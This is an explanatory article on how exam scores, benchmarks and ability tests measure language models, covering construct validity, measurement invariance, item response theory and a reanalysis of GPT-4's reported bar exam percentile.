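# Exam Scores and Ability Tests as Measures of What Language Models Can Do

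## What exams, benchmarks and ability tests are

A large language model is a computer program that has been trained on a very large body of writing and produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model will attempt almost any request put into words, so nobody can check in advance everything that users may ask of it. Developers, buyers and regulators therefore give it a sample of questions, count the right answers and draw conclusions about what it can do. Some of the questions come from exams written for people, such as those that license lawyers and doctors. Researchers wrote others to compare models, often under a heading such as "reasoning" or "knowledge". People can usually agree on the number of right answers more easily than on what to conclude from it.

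### From a question to a score

An item is one question or task in a test. The evaluator turns each item into a prompt, the text that goes into the model, usually with instructions on the form of the answer. A scoring rule converts the model's answer into a number, most often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the average over all items is the model's score. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models.

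Such an average depends on many small choices. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks. They asked each question "zero-shot", meaning without showing the model worked examples first. They sampled 1,000 items from each benchmark that had more than 1,000. Where the scoring rule required an exact match with a stored answer, they added instructions such as "Respond only with a number", because a program cannot easily match a wordy reply to a stored "42". On some of the other benchmarks, the model gives a free-form answer and a second language model grades it.

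These choices can change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study in which models did get a few worked examples. On ten shared benchmarks, the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On four others, where models answered in their own words and the scoring rule required an exact match, the average was 0.25, probably because the two ways of prompting led models to format their answers differently. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the figures are rough, but a model can clearly lose marks for giving a correct answer in the wrong format.

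### Performance and ability

Performance is the share of items that a model gets right on a given test, so it depends on both the model and the test. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. On a test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, it will on average get 72 easy items and 6 hard ones right, for a score of 78%. On a test with 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, the same model will on average get 18 easy items and 24 hard ones right, for a score of 42%. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably think they came from two very different systems.

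José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, gives the general formula. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes average performance as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where π is the system, M is the set of items and the sum runs over every item μ in M. R(π, μ) is the system's result on one item. E stands for the expected value over repeated attempts, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. The remaining term, p(μ), is the weight of each item in the mix. In the example above, the expected results stay at 0.9 and 0.3 throughout, and only p changes. Whoever assembles a test sets p, knowingly or not.

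Unlike a test score, an ability is a property of the model, inferred from its answers, that is supposed to explain its success across many tests. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates the contrast with mazes. One evaluator reports the percentage of mazes in a test that a system solved, and another reports the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test raises the percentage but doesn't change the largest solvable size. According to Burden, a properly estimated capability (Burden's word for ability) should not change when the mix of difficulties changes.

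The second kind of report takes more work to produce. The evaluator has to know what makes one maze harder than another and how success falls off as mazes get harder, and nobody has a measure of difficulty as convenient as width times height for something like language understanding. Percentages are still useful for some purposes. Burden grants that a system scoring 80% is likely better than one scoring 50% on the same test. But a test with few hard items cannot separate two systems that both score 99%, however much they differ.

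### Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation

For a company that knows 80% of its customers' questions are easy, 78% is the right figure and more useful than an abstract level of ability. An average is a good forecast when the test items resemble the work and come in the same proportions. Hernández-Orallo calls this approach task-oriented evaluation and contrasts it with ability-oriented evaluation, which characterises a system by its cognitive abilities. The distinction comes from the 2014 lecture text and *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, the 2016 journal article that largely replaced it.

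The distinction arises from what the system is for. Engineers who build a program to steer a Mars rover know its task and can test it on that task. But users adapt assistants, household robots and similar systems to a variety of jobs, many of which the designers never saw, so the evaluator has no settled M or p for the formula's average. The evaluator should instead try to measure the abilities that such a system brings to an unfamiliar job, among which Hernández-Orallo lists reasoning, inductive learning and verbal skills.

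Hernández-Orallo wrote this before large language models existed, but it fits them closely. In its *ADELE technical blog*, the ADeLe Team, which works on ability-based testing, repeats the argument for today's models. It says that relying on an average score means assuming that the test conditions match the conditions of use, which was reasonable when most systems were specialised but no longer holds for general-purpose ones. Evaluators can measure abilities and still forecast performance on particular tasks. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) want to compare systems as different as drone swarms and diagnostic networks. In *Just aware enough*, they say an evaluation should both predict task performance and generalise to abilities, because without abilities there would be nothing common to compare.

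Hernández-Orallo defines an ability as something that allows its owner to do well across a range of tasks, which go worse without it. An ability need not be enough for any of these tasks. Driving a car requires spatial ability, for example, but a person with plenty of it may still drive badly. A failed task therefore does not by itself show which ability was missing. Grouping many tasks under the name of an ability also does not make a test ability-oriented. Hernández-Orallo argues that the long-running competition for automated planning programs does not test the ability to plan, because the programs could not recognise when a problem called for planning. Their designers did that and added a planning component where one was needed.

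### Exams, labelled benchmarks and estimated abilities

People discussing language models often conflate exams written for humans, benchmarks named after an ability, and procedures that estimate an ability from many test items.

Examiners choose an exam's questions and pass mark to help them make decisions about human candidates. Whether the same score means the same thing for a language model is a question of measurement invariance, which holds when test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Exam questions can also be collected into a benchmark for language models. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists two collections drawn from standardised exams, AGIEval with 8,062 questions and M3Exam with 12,317, among its tests of "knowledge".

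A benchmark's label reflects what its builders hoped to measure, but the result is still the share of right answers, which depends on the mix of items. Yet writers commonly describe such benchmarks as tests of ability. *What is the best model?* (2024), for example, has a category of "benchmarks for ability evaluation", which it defines by performance on a range of practical tasks. A test is "ability-oriented" in this loose sense if it is named after an ability.

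In the strict sense, an ability test infers an ability from the pattern of successes and failures, given how hard or demanding each item is. The best-known tool for this is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together. The result is a position on a scale, not a percentage score on one test. The items may come from an exam or an ordinary benchmark, because the strict sense depends on how the evaluator analyzes the answers. A headline that a model "scored 90% on reasoning" reports an ability only in the loose sense.

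A label can also cover more than one ability. Planning benchmarks usually divide planning into subtasks, and their builders tend to treat weak results on some subtasks as a sign that those are harder. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence for two separate competencies, which respond differently to model size and to "chain of thought" (having a model write out intermediate steps). If that is right, a single planning score combines two abilities that can change independently.

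### Validity, and the case of the driving theory test

Psychologists and educational testers have long distinguished a test score from the construct, which the test is meant to measure but which cannot be observed directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. "Mathematical reasoning abilities" are a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) begins by asking what could justify the claim that a model has them.

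In the British theory test for car drivers, for example, candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then take a hazard perception test, in which they watch traffic clips and spot dangers as they develop. The government's page *Pass mark and test result* gives the pass marks as 43 out of 50 and 44 out of 75. Candidates must reach both before taking the practical driving test. One might describe the construct as the knowledge and judgement that safe driving requires. Examiners can't observe this directly and see only the candidates' clicks and selected answers.

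Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the whole of its construct. Tests that fall short usually cover "only an easily measurable subset", as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) puts it. Fifty questions on road signs would be easy to write and mark, but they would leave out topics such as stopping distances and priority at junctions. Even a perfect set of written questions would not test whether a learner notices a child about to step off the kerb, which the hazard clips partly cover. A test can also be valid enough for one use and not for another. Neither part of the theory test covers steering or braking, which does no harm while a practical test follows but would matter a great deal if the authorities issued licences on the theory test alone.

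Two further checks compare a test's scores with other scores. Convergent validity is the degree to which a test agrees with other good measures of the same construct. For example, learners who do well on the written questions should also do well when an instructor quizzes them on the rules of the road. Discriminant validity is the degree to which a test does not track things it should be distinct from. If theory scores rose and fell mainly with reading speed, the test would be measuring reading. Evaluators can also check scores against what they already know. According to TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, a report from a British transport research organisation, experienced drivers do better at hazard perception because they spot hazards earlier. A test that works should show this difference.

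These comparisons are weaker for language models, because few benchmarks have passed any such check and there is seldom a trusted measure to compare them with. The constructs they are meant to measure are often vague as well. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators should borrow the methods of social science, and point out that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning start from different ideas of what it is. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's developers had in mind what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Two such tests could rank models differently even if neither is defective.

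Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. This could happen even if benchmarks with each label also measured a distinct ability, because one broad ability could account for most of the variation in nearly all the scores. The analysis did not correct for this. Still, the finding means that a high "reasoning" score is weak evidence of anything specific to reasoning.

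BBQ tests social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher. The form of the test also affected the results. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free answers tended to rank models alike, even when the benchmarks covered different subjects.

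Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts results outside the test, such as crashes in the case of a driving test. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, studied the hazard test that Queensland, Australia, introduced for new drivers in 2008. Drivers who scored below a statistically derived pass mark were 25% more likely than the others (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%) to have a crash while driving, excluding parking and reversing, over a one-year period. An effect of that size can justify a licensing rule for every new driver in a state, though it is little help in predicting whether a particular driver will crash. Burden regards prediction as the point of evaluation, since anyone who declares a system fit for purpose is forecasting how it will behave in use. To support such a forecast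 for a language model, an evaluator needs results from the model's actual work, collected separately from the test, just as the driving study needed crash records.

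## Whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a model

An established exam already has advantages that the builder of a new benchmark would have to create. Professional examiners write the questions, past papers are often public, and the difficulty rises from one school grade to the next. Large numbers of people have already taken the exam, so a machine's score can be compared with theirs. For these reasons, *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016) proposes standardized tests as a key component of any measure of progress in AI.

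### The case for exams

Clark and Etzioni, then at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wanted a test that was clearly measurable, graded in difficulty, hard to game, ambitious but realistic, and motivating. School science exams seemed to meet these criteria. In one fourth-grade question, pupils planning a roller-skate race must choose a surface from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. A program that only counts which words occur together gets this wrong, because "grass" often appears near "race" and "sand" near "surface". Answering reliably requires knowing that skating works best on a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth. The questions also vary so much that no single trick should work on all of them.

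On unseen multiple-choice questions without diagrams, the institute's own program, Aristo, scored 75% at fourth-grade level, 63% at eighth-grade level and 41% at twelfth-grade level. School grade was therefore a fair guide to how difficult questions were for this program. No system in 2016 came close to passing a full fourth-grade science exam, but by 2023 OpenAI had reported a bar exam score in the 90th percentile for GPT-4. Clark and Etzioni thought that a machine that passed such tests would have several skills people associate with intelligence, but would not necessarily be intelligent.

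Examiners leave out what every candidate knows, because a question that everyone gets right doesn't distinguish between candidates. Davis (2014) objects, in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, that examiners can take this knowledge for granted in a person but not in a machine. He gives the example that a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag, even if you try to fold it. Davis went through a 75-question practice paper for the SAT physics test and found eight questions that drew on knowledge of the everyday world, mostly in very minor ways.

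Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test such knowledge indirectly. In one question, pupils read about two identical plants, one near a sunny window and one in a dark room, and must name what the experiment tests. To answer "light", a pupil must know that a plant near a window gets light. This reasoning is sound for pupils, but applying it to a machine assumes that the machine can only reach the right answer the way a pupil would. A program that had processed many descriptions of plant experiments might get the same mark by picking "light" without being able to work out anything else about windows.

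### Why a score's meaning belongs to a population

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) turns this worry into a general argument about measurement. Test makers start from a theory of the construct and write items that should reflect it. They try the items on a sample of the intended test-takers, estimate how strongly each item relates to the construct, and drop or rewrite the items that do badly. The meaning of a score depends on what the test makers learned about that population. The SAT would also produce a number for a seven-year-old, and a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might show zero, but neither number would have its usual meaning.

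Sühr and colleagues distinguish two ways a test made for people can fail to transfer to models. In a population mismatch, the construct, or trait the test is meant to measure, may exist in models, but the test makers estimated the link between items and construct from human answers, and that link may differ in models. Evaluators could repair this by collecting answers from many models and estimating the link again. In a construct mismatch, the construct summarises regularities in human behaviour that have no counterpart in a model, so new estimates would not help because the model has no such trait to measure.

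The usual measurement model makes "link" precise. For each item i,

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where X_i is the score on the item and ξ is the ability. The intercept α_i is the expected score of a test-taker whose ability is zero, which by convention is the average of a reference group. The loading λ_i is the amount by which the expected score rises for each unit of ability, and ε_i covers everything else, such as luck and slips. In symbols, measurement invariance means that

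F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of ability y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. Once you know the ability, the group tells you nothing more. Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers estimate the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and compare them. They often settle for a weaker condition, scalar invariance, which requires equal intercepts and loadings but lets the noise differ.

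### An invented example

Suppose a law exam has 50 items that require candidates to state a rule and 50 that require them to apply rules to new facts. (All the numbers are invented.) Human candidates who score higher on one half tend to score higher on the other. For a human candidate whose ability is ξ standard deviations from the average, the expected mark is 30 + 10ξ on each half and 60 + 20ξ in total. The pass mark is 70. Two language models also take the exam, and the newer one was trained on more legal text.

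| Candidate | Recall (of 50) | Application (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ability 0.5 | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Person, ability −0.8 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Older model | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| Newer model | 48 | 22 | 70 |

The newer model and the first person both pass with 70. A law firm that treats the two scores alike will expect the model to get about 35 of 50 fresh application problems right, but the model will get about 22, like the person who failed badly. No single value of ξ fits the model, because its recall mark corresponds to an ability of 1.8 and its application mark to −0.8. Comparing the two models on the human scale is also misleading. Going from 62 to 70 looks like a gain of 0.4 standard deviations in legal competence, but all of it came from recall. For these two models, the application items have zero loading on whatever improved.

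*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that equal total scores can differ in meaning even where scalar invariance holds. Every score contains some luck, so the best estimate of a test-taker's ability lies between their score and their group's average. If the groups have different averages, the same score leads to different estimates. This effect is small on a reliable test. Suppose ability accounts for 90% of the variation in total scores in both groups, and the groups' averages lie one standard deviation apart. By Sočan's formula, two people from different groups with the same score then differ in expected ability by a tenth of a standard deviation, far less than the gap in the invented example.

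### What happens when researchers check

The most direct checks of invariance use personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. People who agree that they are extraverted mostly disagree that they are introverted, but the models tended to agree with both statements. On a second questionnaire, people's answers sorted into five clusters, one for each trait the test was designed to measure, but no model's answers did. In the 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues, the trait of open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in people's answers to one item about being inventive, but only about 6% of the variation across 100 runs of GPT-4.

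That is good evidence against inferring a personality from those models' answers, but weaker evidence about exams, because personality items have no right answer, the models are now old, and variation between repeated runs of one model is not the same thing as variation between people.

For exams, researchers have mostly done a simpler check of whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models, as they should be if the exam measures the same thing in both. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on questions from the US medical licensing exam, the SAT and Cambridge English tests, using difficulty values from real students. They first asked the models to predict how hard each question would be for students, and the predictions matched the students' results poorly (average rank correlation 0.28). They then had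 the models answer the questions and estimated difficulty from the models' own mistakes, which agreed with human difficulty even less. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models.

Part of that result would appear with any very strong group. Professors would also find nearly every SAT question easy, leaving few mistakes to compare with other people's. But a similar mismatch appears in smaller models. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 models of very different sizes and measured the probability each gave to the right answer, which is more detailed than marking answers right or wrong. The correlation between this probability and the share of people who answered correctly ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 on intermediate-level English reading questions and was lower on most other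 sets. On some fourth-grade history questions, several models gave the right answer a higher probability when the question was harder for pupils. Model size made no clear difference.

Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-Eval*, used China's 2024 college entrance exam and tested models released before the exam took place, which rules out leaked questions. They fitted the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. The fitted curve predicted the models' marks worse than a flat average would have. Their difficulty ratings came from expert judgement and comparisons by language models, so the result is weaker evidence about human candidates than the two studies with student data. They also report that the mismatch shrank when they measured difficulty by how much reasoning OpenAI's o1 model wrote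 for each question. If so, some questions are harder than others for models too, but the order of difficulty differs from the one in the ratings.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the research as uneven, with models able to preserve much of the human order of difficulty but to a degree that varies widely between subjects and tests. Invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in models as in people, therefore has to be established for each exam. Without it, a model's percentile among human candidates correctly shows how its marks compare with theirs, but whether it also reflects the model's competence is untested.

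### The weight of subject knowledge

The invented law exam gave recall half the marks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think real professional exams give it even more weight. In 2023, after OpenAI publicised GPT-4's exam results, they argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that such exams, especially the bar exam, overemphasise subject knowledge and underemphasise practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standard format. They point out that a lawyer's job does not consist of answering bar exam questions all day. Subject knowledge is also what language models are best at.

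Professions accept exams that mostly test what is easy to mark because examiners can infer some of a human candidate's other abilities from the result. Someone who has learned enough law to pass has usually spent years in law school and practised applying it. The objection to using these exams on models is that this inference fails, since a model may have acquired the knowledge without the practice.

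Narayanan and Kapoor offered no measurements to support their objection, but the studies of question difficulty are consistent with it. Li and colleagues found that models predicted difficulty worst on the medical exam, with an average correlation of 0.13, and best on SAT mathematics, with 0.41. Säuberli and colleagues found better agreement on reading than on history and economics. One plausible reason is that an obscure fact makes a question hard for a student but not much harder for a model. The objection also depends on the balance of strengths in 2023 models. It weakens if later models apply rules as well as they recall them, and separate marks for recall and application could show whether that has happened, while a single total cannot.

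### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and denies that skill at any fixed task, however practical, demonstrates intelligence in a machine. People have to learn chess, so if a person plays it well, we can infer that they are good at learning. A machine can play well without being good at learning, because its developers can build in their own knowledge of the task or supply enormous amounts of training data. Chollet describes a program that only stores game situations, each with a good move, and responds to a new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it would beat any video game, though it could barely cope with anything new.

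Developers can "buy" skill this way, as Chollet puts it. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, taking into account how far those tasks differ from what it has met before. A test of intelligence so defined has to control for what the system already knew. Exams for people don't control for this, since human candidates start from roughly similar positions and have only so many years to study. Chollet built ARC to meet this requirement. It is a set of abstract puzzles that should be new to both the system and its developers.

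Chollet's argument holds, but it concerns only what task performance shows about a system's ability to learn. He grants that performance is a good measure when the task is all one wants from the system. A hospital that needs drug interactions looked up correctly has no reason to care how efficiently the model learned them. The argument is also harder to make for language models than for the 2019 examples, which were programs trained for a single game. Success across hundreds of different exams is harder to achieve by training for one task at a time, which was Clark and Etzioni's point about variety. Chollet's answer is that adding more tasks changes little if developers know all of them in advance and can train for them. How much good marks across many exams show about learning therefore depends on how new the questions were to the model, which the marks don't record.

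### What is left of a score without invariance

If invariance fails, we can't conclude that a model that scored like a person who passed is as competent as that person, but the score still has other uses. In the invented example, the newer model answered 70 questions correctly, so someone with 100 similar questions can expect about 70 right answers. Reported as 48 and 22, the same result would even be a useful warning. A score may also predict how well models do their work, which is largely a separate question from invariance. Sočan cites a theorem by the statistician Roger Millsap showing that a test can relate scores to ability in the same way in two groups, or predict outcomes in the same way, but can do both only under narrow conditions.

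Sühr and colleagues tell evaluators to stop giving models human tests, but they accept using benchmark scores to rank models. They also grant that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights. In support of ranking, they point to experiments in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. The accuracy of individual systems changed a good deal, but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are this stable when all the systems learned from the same data. Competing language models learned from different data, so their ranking on one exam may not carry over to another.

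Researchers disagree about how much measurement invariance is needed even for comparing groups of people. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that failures of invariance in cross-cultural surveys are inconclusive and inconsequential. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that key parts of that argument are conceptually and statistically wrong. Exact invariance is rare between any two groups, so it is more useful to know how large the departure is and whether it would change a decision. Few people have tried to find this out for language models taking professional exams.

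### Benchmarks named after human traits

A benchmark made for models has no human pass mark to misread, unless its builders add a human baseline. It can still have the construct problem, because the name given to what it measures may be wrong. Sühr and colleagues trace how these names became broader. In 2020, the MMLU paper said that its large set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects measured knowledge acquired in training. By 2024, the paper on its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", a claim the MMLU paper had not made.

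To illustrate what evidence a claim to measure intelligence needs, Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers justify its name by showing that models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, this agreement counts against IntelliBench, since all of them might be measuring the amount of computation used in training. A benchmark of "mathematical reasoning" also needs evidence that it measures what its name claims. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that such a benchmark should agree more closely with other mathematics benchmarks than with history trivia.

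Invariance can fail between models as well. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law raises a model's average far more than extra training on chemistry, but the higher average would not show that the model had become more intelligent. Invariance can also fail between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with their English versions. On average across ten languages, 48% of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty from the English originals, even after accounting for differences in overall ability. For MMLU, the figure was 32% across six languages.

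Ability benchmarks named after human traits therefore face the same objection, but their builders are better placed to answer it because they can calibrate on models from the start. They would first need a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many are adaptations of a few originals, and a sample of near-copies could make almost any test look consistent.

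## What happened when models sat human exams

At the end of 2022, language models were still failing the bar exam, which US states use to license lawyers. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports 107 runs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on sample exams for the multiple-choice section. The model trailed human candidates by about 17% on average. In March 2023, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-4, and announced that it had passed the bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers.

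### The exam table of 2023

The announcement rested on a table in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which has 34 rows of exam results. OpenAI took the questions from public materials and wrote separate prompts for multiple-choice and free-response questions. It combined the marks by each exam's published method and estimated the percentile of human candidates that the total corresponded to. GPT-4 had no special training for these exams, but it had met a minority of the questions in its general training. For each exam, OpenAI also worked out a score without those questions and reported the lower of the two. These are some of the rows:

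| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (~10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (~90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (~40th) | 163 (~88th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 154 (~63rd) | 169 (~99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (~54th) | 4 of 6 (~54th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
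| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 46% | 77% |

The table quickly became news. Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* went through it exam by exam and noted that GPT-4 had not improved on the writing tests. That makes the bar result odd, because written answers make up half of the mark. Even so, Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* still puts GPT-4 "ahead of 90% of the humans that have taken the test".

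OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions covering 57 subjects. *AGIEval* (2023) took its questions from official admission tests, qualification exams and advanced competitions, in Chinese and English, on the grounds that such tests are officially recognised standards for human capabilities. GPT-4 correctly answered 95% of the SAT mathematics questions and 92.5% of the questions from the English test in China's college entrance exam. OpenAI's own SAT mathematics result for GPT-4 was 700 out of 800, at about the 89th percentile. The two SAT results are compatible, because one is a percentage of correct answers and the other is a scaled score, but readers who saw only one could form different impressions of the model depending on which they saw.

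### Who GPT-4 was compared with

The Uniform Bar Exam has a multiple-choice half and a written half, which count equally. GPT-4 scored 158 on the first and 140 on the second, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam pass candidates at 270.

The percentile is harder to trace. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) identifies a possible source in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam. A footnote in the draft mentions a percentile chart "generally available online". The best-known charts of that kind come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

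February is an unusual month to choose because most new law graduates sit the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were retaking the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. On the charts Martínez used, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score therefore ranked high partly because many of the people it was ranked against had already failed the exam.

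On the July chart, 298 falls to about the 68th percentile. July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% nationally, who score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time takers, and then among first-time takers who passed:

| Comparison group | Total | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
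| July candidates, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time takers | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* gives the bottom left figure as the 45th percentile in its results section but as the 48th in its abstract.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time takers are a sensible choice for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates, and those who passed for comparing it with new lawyers. The last row makes GPT-4's score look worse than it is, because anyone who barely passes is at the very bottom of that group, and a candidate can clear the pass mark by 28 points and still rank below the middle. Martínez also points out that lawyers gain little from scoring above the pass mark, whereas a higher LSAT score helps with admission to selective schools. A high bar exam percentile therefore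 means less than a high LSAT percentile, for both people and models.

### Working the percentile

Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A score's rank then depends on how many standard deviations it lies above or below the mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ

First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so Martínez doubled this figure to get a mean total of 287.6. No official source gives the standard deviation of the totals, so Martínez inferred it from the pass mark and the first-time pass rate in New York. Martínez placed GPT-4's score of 298, which is 10.4 points above the mean, at the 62nd percentile. On a bell curve, that percentile is 0.305 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation is about 34 points (10.4 / 0.305).

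With the same standard deviation and a mean of 282, the middle score in July, GPT-4 would be 16 points, or 0.47 standard deviations, above the mean. That is the 68th percentile, as on the July chart. With February's 264, it would be one standard deviation above the mean, at the 84th percentile. The February chart puts it higher still because scores there are less spread out. Their standard deviation has to be about 28 for 300 to be at the 90th percentile. Near the middle of the curve, a one-point change in the mean moves the rank by roughly one percentile, so a seemingly small choice about which test-takers to include can change the reported percentile.

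The same arithmetic shows that the 45th percentile is a better figure than the 48th for GPT-4's score of 298. In Martínez's table for first-timers, 62% score below GPT-4 and 31% score below the pass mark of 270. So 31% of first-timers (62 − 31) pass with a lower score than GPT-4, which is 45% of the 69% who pass. The 48th percentile appears in another of the paper's tables as the rank of a score of 300, which may be how it got into the abstract.

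### The essay marks and the prompt

All these ranks assume the score of 298 is correct. The multiple-choice half of it appears reliable, because when Martínez repeated the test with official questions, the model got 75.6% right over 50 runs, compared with 75.7% in the original.

GPT-4's score on the written half is less certain. In a real exam, trained graders work from a detailed points sheet for each question, and first mark 30 practice essays to make sure they agree. Katz and colleagues, some of whom are lawyers, instead compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" published by Maryland. Those answers came from candidates who passed, but only the state's board knows their marks. The graders of GPT-4's essays also knew at first that they were marking a machine. Independent lawyers later marked blinded samples and gave equal or higher marks, which gives the original score some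 support, but they too seem to have worked without the official points sheets.

Katz and colleagues had already argued that errors of this kind were unlikely to be large enough to turn a pass into a fail. Martínez largely agrees, since the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to erase a 28-point margin. The percentile is more sensitive to such errors. If the essays deserved 9 fewer points, their rank among first-time takers would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th. By the arithmetic above, the rank of the total score would drop from the 62nd to about the 52nd.

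A model's score also depends on the prompt. When Martínez simply told GPT-4 to answer the question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With a prompt that included worked examples and asked for answers in a set format, it got 79.5%. After scaling, those results put GPT-4 at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test-takers on that half of the exam. This 23-point difference came from a choice left to the evaluator, whereas examiners fix the conditions for human candidates.

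### Professional tests since GPT-4, and saturation

Some published bar exam results for the next model, GPT-4o, were based on few questions. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 15 of 20 sample multiple-choice questions correctly, and calls this comparable to GPT-4's 75.7%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. In medicine, GPT-4's 75% on a self-assessment test for doctors was a strong result in 2023. By 2025, many of the licensing questions in Li and colleagues' study were trivial for models.

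Evaluators now tend to compare the newest models on work tasks. The *APEX Benchmarks* from Mercor, a company that builds tests with professionals, include a set of tasks from corporate law, investment banking and management consulting, each meant to take several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on this set with 75.5% (±4.7 points), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5% (±4.9). The margins overlap, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. These scores are shares of tasks completed, so they aren't directly comparable with the exam marks from 2023.

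Old tests are dropped partly because of saturation, which occurs when leading models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Some of the 2023 exams left little room for improvement from the start. GPT-4 already had the top mark of 5 in AP Biology, which 15% of candidates get, so no later model could do better on it. Tests written to be harder have since become saturated too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and combines the results in an index, dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September for this reason. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's description of its methods, now lists it as a "legacy" test, along with MMLU-Pro and a 2025 mathematics competition. None of the nine tests in the current index is a licensing exam.

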